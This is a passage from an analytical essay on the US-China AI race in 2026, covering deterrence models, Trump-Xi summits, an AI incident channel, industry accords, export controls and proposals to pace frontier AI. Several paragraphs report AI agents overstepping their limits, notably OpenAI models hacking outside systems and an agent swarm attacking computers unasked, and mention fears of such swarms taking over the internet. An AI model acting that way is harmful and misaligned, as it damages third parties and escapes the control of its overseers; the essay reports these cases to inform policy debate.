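A higher risk of catastrophe can make the leader's threat to restart less credible. The values above assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the underlying scenario puts it at 80 percent. At that level, the leader would rather let a cheating follower go ahead than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart is not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

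Even when all the conditions are right, an agreement is only one possible outcome. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium in Gan's model, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. Two governments could therefore still race after signing the agreement and paying for the inspectors.

Plan A's second pause would last about five years, far longer than 18.9 months. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gan's follower breaks out with its whole research programme, while a government cheating under Plan A would have only its hidden chips. If the follower had only 1.5 percent of its compute, its own research would run at about an eighth of its normal speed, and catching up would take about 26 months instead of 12 by the simple formula above. If inspectors also kept new chips from reaching the hidden sites, that window would shrink much more slowly. But a government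 that expelled the inspectors and used its whitesites openly would regain all its chips, including those added during the pause.

The most direct remedy would be to stop adding chips. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one contributor to the plan prefers a version that severely restricts the supply of chips but lets algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Plan A instead holds back algorithms while compute grows, so that people can enjoy the benefits of AI during the delay. Each version lets one source of progress continue, and either source would eventually let a smaller hidden site do what once required a large one.

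## What are the United States and China doing now?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to limit chips, training runs or models.

Much of the evidence cited for a race to deployment shows only that a government is moving fast or only that it fears a rival, not that the fear is causing the haste. Signs of restraint are just as easy to misread, because a promise to hold back is weak evidence of restraint unless it stops a government from doing something it would otherwise have done.

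### Signs of a rush

The US government talks openly about winning the AI race. In July 2025 the White House published a national AI strategy called *Winning the Race*, which treats unchallenged technological dominance as a matter of national security. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

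Orders to the armed forces are better evidence of a rush to deploy than slogans are, because a government can talk about winning while it tests its systems carefully. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to get the newest models to its users within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying AI. The memo also created a board that can waive internal rules that slow adoption. In it, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

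This is the clearest official statement of the thinking behind a race to deployment, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon has deployed anything it thought unsafe. Thirty days may be plenty of time to test a model that summarises supply reports, which can fail without killing anyone, but the same deadline would be alarming for a model that picks targets.

China's leaders want military AI quickly too. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in October 2022 to speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities, and China displayed air, land and sea drones at a military parade in September 2025. No comparable Chinese order to tolerate imperfect alignment is public, but this is weak evidence of caution because the Chinese military publishes far less about its plans than the US military does. But the party has its own reason to distrust weapons that act alone, since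 it insists on tight control over its commanders.

Laboratories' use of their own models is harder to see and probably matters more. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He added that companies should use AI this way very carefully, if at all. Anthropic was doing so at the time, as METR's estimate of its acceleration suggests, and it continued even though Amodei believed the whole industry, including his own company, was moving too fast.

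OpenAI's conduct looks worse. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the company's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. This was hasty, but the connection to China is unclear. OpenAI's closest competitors are American, and it could have made the same choice if China had no AI industry.

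The US government has not behaved as if winning were its only concern, either. Rendall and colleagues point to its repeated loosening of chip controls, including its decision to allow sales of the H200 to China for a 25 percent fee. A government sure that the next two years would decide everything would be unlikely to sell its rival good chips in return for such a fee.

### What the summits produced

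Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and expected to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the earlier meetings they extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027, so their threats against each other over chips and rare earths remained suspended.

The United States and China agreed at the Beijing summit in May to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026) in the state-run *China Daily*. Relations were tense at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists recent American sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries, along with the White House memo on distillation.

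#### Washington, September

The Washington summit ended on 25 September with more concrete results. The White House published its list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American fact sheet lists the same dialogue and channel, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to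 call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list still called it artificial intelligence.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

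A channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents could still be useful. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for the start of a war. A call within the hour, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might persuade the officials that it was an accident.

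A crisis line works only if someone answers it. War on the Rocks traces the first crisis link between Washington and Beijing to a presidential telephone line announced in April 1998. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In both cases China may have seen silence as a way to show displeasure, and it could use a new line for AI the same way.

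Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the two countries can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The incident channel is narrow enough, but the dialogue on "risks and benefits" could cover almost any dispute about AI, including chip controls, and could break down over one of those disputes. Before the September summit, Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

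#### Shenzhen, November

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what sounded like a real limit on deployment. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from one television interview:

- People should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
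- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person being involved.

Suppose a general approves an attack by 1,000 drones, which then choose their own targets. This satisfies the third version, because a person launched the operation. It probably breaks the first, because each choice of target is a military decision. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether a single drone strike counts as a major action.

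Under the loosest reading of the promise, the United States would have to change little. Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, and generals do not want weapons that could start a war on their own. The strictest reading would rule out weapons that both countries are developing. The wording comes from Bessent's description on television, so the Chinese government could easily give a different account later.

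In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which sets a precedent for a firmer agreement. Both governments confirmed this in their own accounts. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes building on the affirmation with official talks about military AI. CNAS (2026) suggests starting from a set of American principles that 54 other countries support, but warns that China has a poor record of keeping promises, such as a 2015 cybersecurity agreement.

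Reports from Shenzhen also mentioned "minimum guardrails" for AI, and AsiaOne mentions "other safeguards" without listing them. Trump reportedly opposed global rules for AI at the same meeting, in line with existing American policy. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Washington was thus willing to make promises directly to Beijing without letting anyone else supervise them.

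### What binds anyone?

On 29 September, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirms that it creates no legally binding rules.

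The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so it leaves room for stricter rules. Its signatories already disagree with the White House about how much they have achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The US government's access to new models has had more effect. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July. The *Washington Examiner* describes the forced withdrawal as a response to a hacking incident linked to China. OpenAI then limited the first release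 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice.

This was real restraint, since two of the best models in the world went offline for almost three weeks. But it was meant to protect a lead as well as to prevent harm. A government that withdraws a model because Chinese hackers might use it could still give the same model to its own cyber forces. Officials can also use the 30 days of early access either to look for dangers or to prepare the model for military use. The second use would help the Pentagon meet its own 30-day deadline.

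China has had binding rules for longer. Since August 2023, they have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government cares a great deal about political content, so a model could pass the assessment by avoiding forbidden topics and still be good at writing computer viruses.

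| Step | Date | Who says so | What makes anyone comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Both governments | Each side's interest in using it |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | May and September 2026 | Both governments | The same |
| People involved in military decisions | November 2026 | US Treasury Secretary | No known penalty |
| White House accord with six companies | September 2026 | White House and the companies | Reputation |
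| Early American access to models | June 2026 | US government | Voluntary, but with export controls in the background |
| Chinese rules for public AI services | Since August 2023 | Chinese government | Chinese law |

Of the measures in the table, the two with some force apply to each country's own companies and focus on what outsiders can use. China's 2023 rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public, and a 30-day wait before release doesn't stop an American laboratory from using the model for its own research on day one. Both governments therefore place the fewest restrictions on internal use, the kind of deployment most likely to speed up the race.

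### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race.

China's plans mostly focus on deploying AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to bring AI into industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. Its main numerical target is more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, rising to over 90 percent by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets with models a year behind the frontier. Xi also talked about adoption when he spoke to business leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) quotes him saying that innovations had spread through "hundreds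 of trades and industries" and reached millions of households.

Spending is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A national AI investment fund that China created in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), less than a fifth of what the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure in a single year. The state-owned Bank of China promised another trillion yuan over five years for the whole AI industry, including robotics. That is about $27 billion a year, far less than the American technology companies' budgets.

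Low spending is ambiguous, though, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. A country that wants to race but can't get enough chips may look much like one that doesn't want to race. The country short of chips would also publish its models, since it lacks the chips to serve customers abroad, and focus on applications that need less computing power.

China's purchases of the chips it is allowed to buy are therefore more revealing. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, which he put down to their attempt to build their own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest by 2028 would want every H200 it could get, because China's own factories could not supply as much computing power as a large purchase before then. A government that expected the contest to last ten or twenty years might well tell its companies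 to wait and buy from Huawei.

The choice suggests that Beijing puts independence ahead of speed, although Bessent had an interest in making the sales look harmless, and Chinese companies could until recently rent better chips abroad. It also fits a different kind of effort, in chipmaking, which China is conducting with Manhattan Project secrecy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML sells, and that the government's target was to produce working chips by 2028.

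#### The case that it is racing

Some Chinese companies openly say they want superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was AI able to improve itself and far surpass people. Alibaba was then investing 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, had earlier said AGI was his company's aim. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report by Jared Perlo that superintelligence was entering the Chinese discussion and that some Americans had noticed.

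The party leadership has also shown interest. In April 2023 the Politburo, its top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence" and to its risks. China had already announced in 2017 that it intended to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Executives also have reasons to exaggerate. Wu was selling cloud computing, and a company that promises superintelligence needs a lot of computing power. American executives say the same things, but few people treat a speech by Mark Zuckerberg as a statement of American policy. On the public evidence, Rendall and colleagues seem right about the Chinese government, while their critics are right about the ambitions of several companies.

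That distinction could disappear quickly. If Beijing decided that superintelligence was close, it could give one laboratory most of the country's best chips and would have little reason to announce it. Rendall and colleagues accept that China might start to race if it came to believe the American story. Beijing says it wants a fair relationship instead. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, defines this partly as "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". This principle is convenient for the country that is behind, but it also shows Washington which American aim Beijing finds threatening.

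China could also rush to deploy AI without pursuing superintelligence. A ministry that must reach 90 percent adoption by 2030 has a reason to put agents into hospitals and power grids before anyone has tested them properly. This haste would come from a domestic target rather than fear of a rival, but the accidents could be just as bad.

### How companies shape the race

Governments learn much of what they know about frontier AI from the companies that build it, and these companies have a stake in what the governments conclude.

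*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, treats technology companies as power brokers in the US-China race. Rendall and colleagues draw on it to say that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, and that racing makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety or discuss the risks openly. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

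Rendall and colleagues think some of these people believe the story and others may be inflating the threat on purpose. They compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from a tougher policy. During the missile gap debate, for example, the US Air Force wanted more missiles, and its analysts produced some of the highest estimates of how many the Soviet Union had.

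American AI companies want different things from Washington. Nvidia earns money from Chinese customers, so it has argued that America stays ahead by selling to them. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and supports tight export controls. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, in August 2026, on the importance of steps that speed up American innovation "and slow geopolitical rivals". All three companies appeal to American leadership, and Washington has at various times given each part of what it wanted.

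A claim that benefits a company can still be true. American officials had their own worries about Chinese power, and they restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019, three years before ChatGPT made AI laboratories famous. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is strongest if it covers only the race to superintelligence. China competes with the United States in chips, applications and military technology, and has said so for years.

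Companies can also restrain a government. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. A single company's refusal may achieve little when the government can turn to that company's competitors, and the dispute gives other companies a reason to hesitate before refusing.

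### Proposals to slow the frontier

By late 2026, some of the people leading AI development were asking for it to slow down. In the first of two essays on "pacing the frontier", Amodei argued that AI was advancing faster than the work to make it safe. This acceleration and the Hugging Face incident had changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similar faults but greater abilities could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

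Amodei wants companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

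Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei says the second needs government support, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to reveal the problems researchers now need to study.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turns this into an outline for American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits matter most for the arms race because they would restrict how a laboratory uses its own models to build their successors. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, already requires large developers to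 assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

Anthropic also voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period. Even if the wait delayed all of the company's work, it would use up between 5 and 15 percent of an American lead of three to nine months. That is a small loss, but two weeks is also very little time to find and fix a dangerous flaw.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested defining the limits by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. At that point neither company had agreed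 to a limit.

#### Would slowing down help China?

Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, warn that it would cause the United States to lose its lead. The warning has some merit for any step that only American companies take. If they made no progress for nine months while Chinese laboratories continued at full speed, the lead would disappear by every estimate given earlier.

The critics overlook how much Chinese laboratories learn from American papers, products and model outputs. Slower American progress would also slow them down somewhat. Amodei isn't proposing to stop either, and a country with far more chips may be able to slow down without losing its lead. The criticism is also weaker if Beijing is mainly spreading AI through its economy, since it would then have less interest in using the time to overtake the United States.

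Amodei proposes combining a slowdown with export controls. He calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants Washington to seek an understanding with China while denying it American chips. These two aims are hard to reconcile because China would be accepting limits from a rival that openly intends to stay ahead, much as the Soviet Union was asked to do under the Baruch Plan.

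Asia Times (2026) reported before the Washington summit that Chinese state media attributed American interest in AI talks to fear of losing, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened at the talks. Washington did so on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new chip rule among the main threats to the détente.

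Evaluators embedded in AI laboratories might help with this distrust. The formal models suggest that a state is more likely to hold back if it can see its rival holding back, and evaluators could report that a laboratory's safety tests were still running. For now, these evaluators would mostly be Americans reporting on American companies. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe them, and the US government would want to know who was monitoring the laboratories in Hangzhou.
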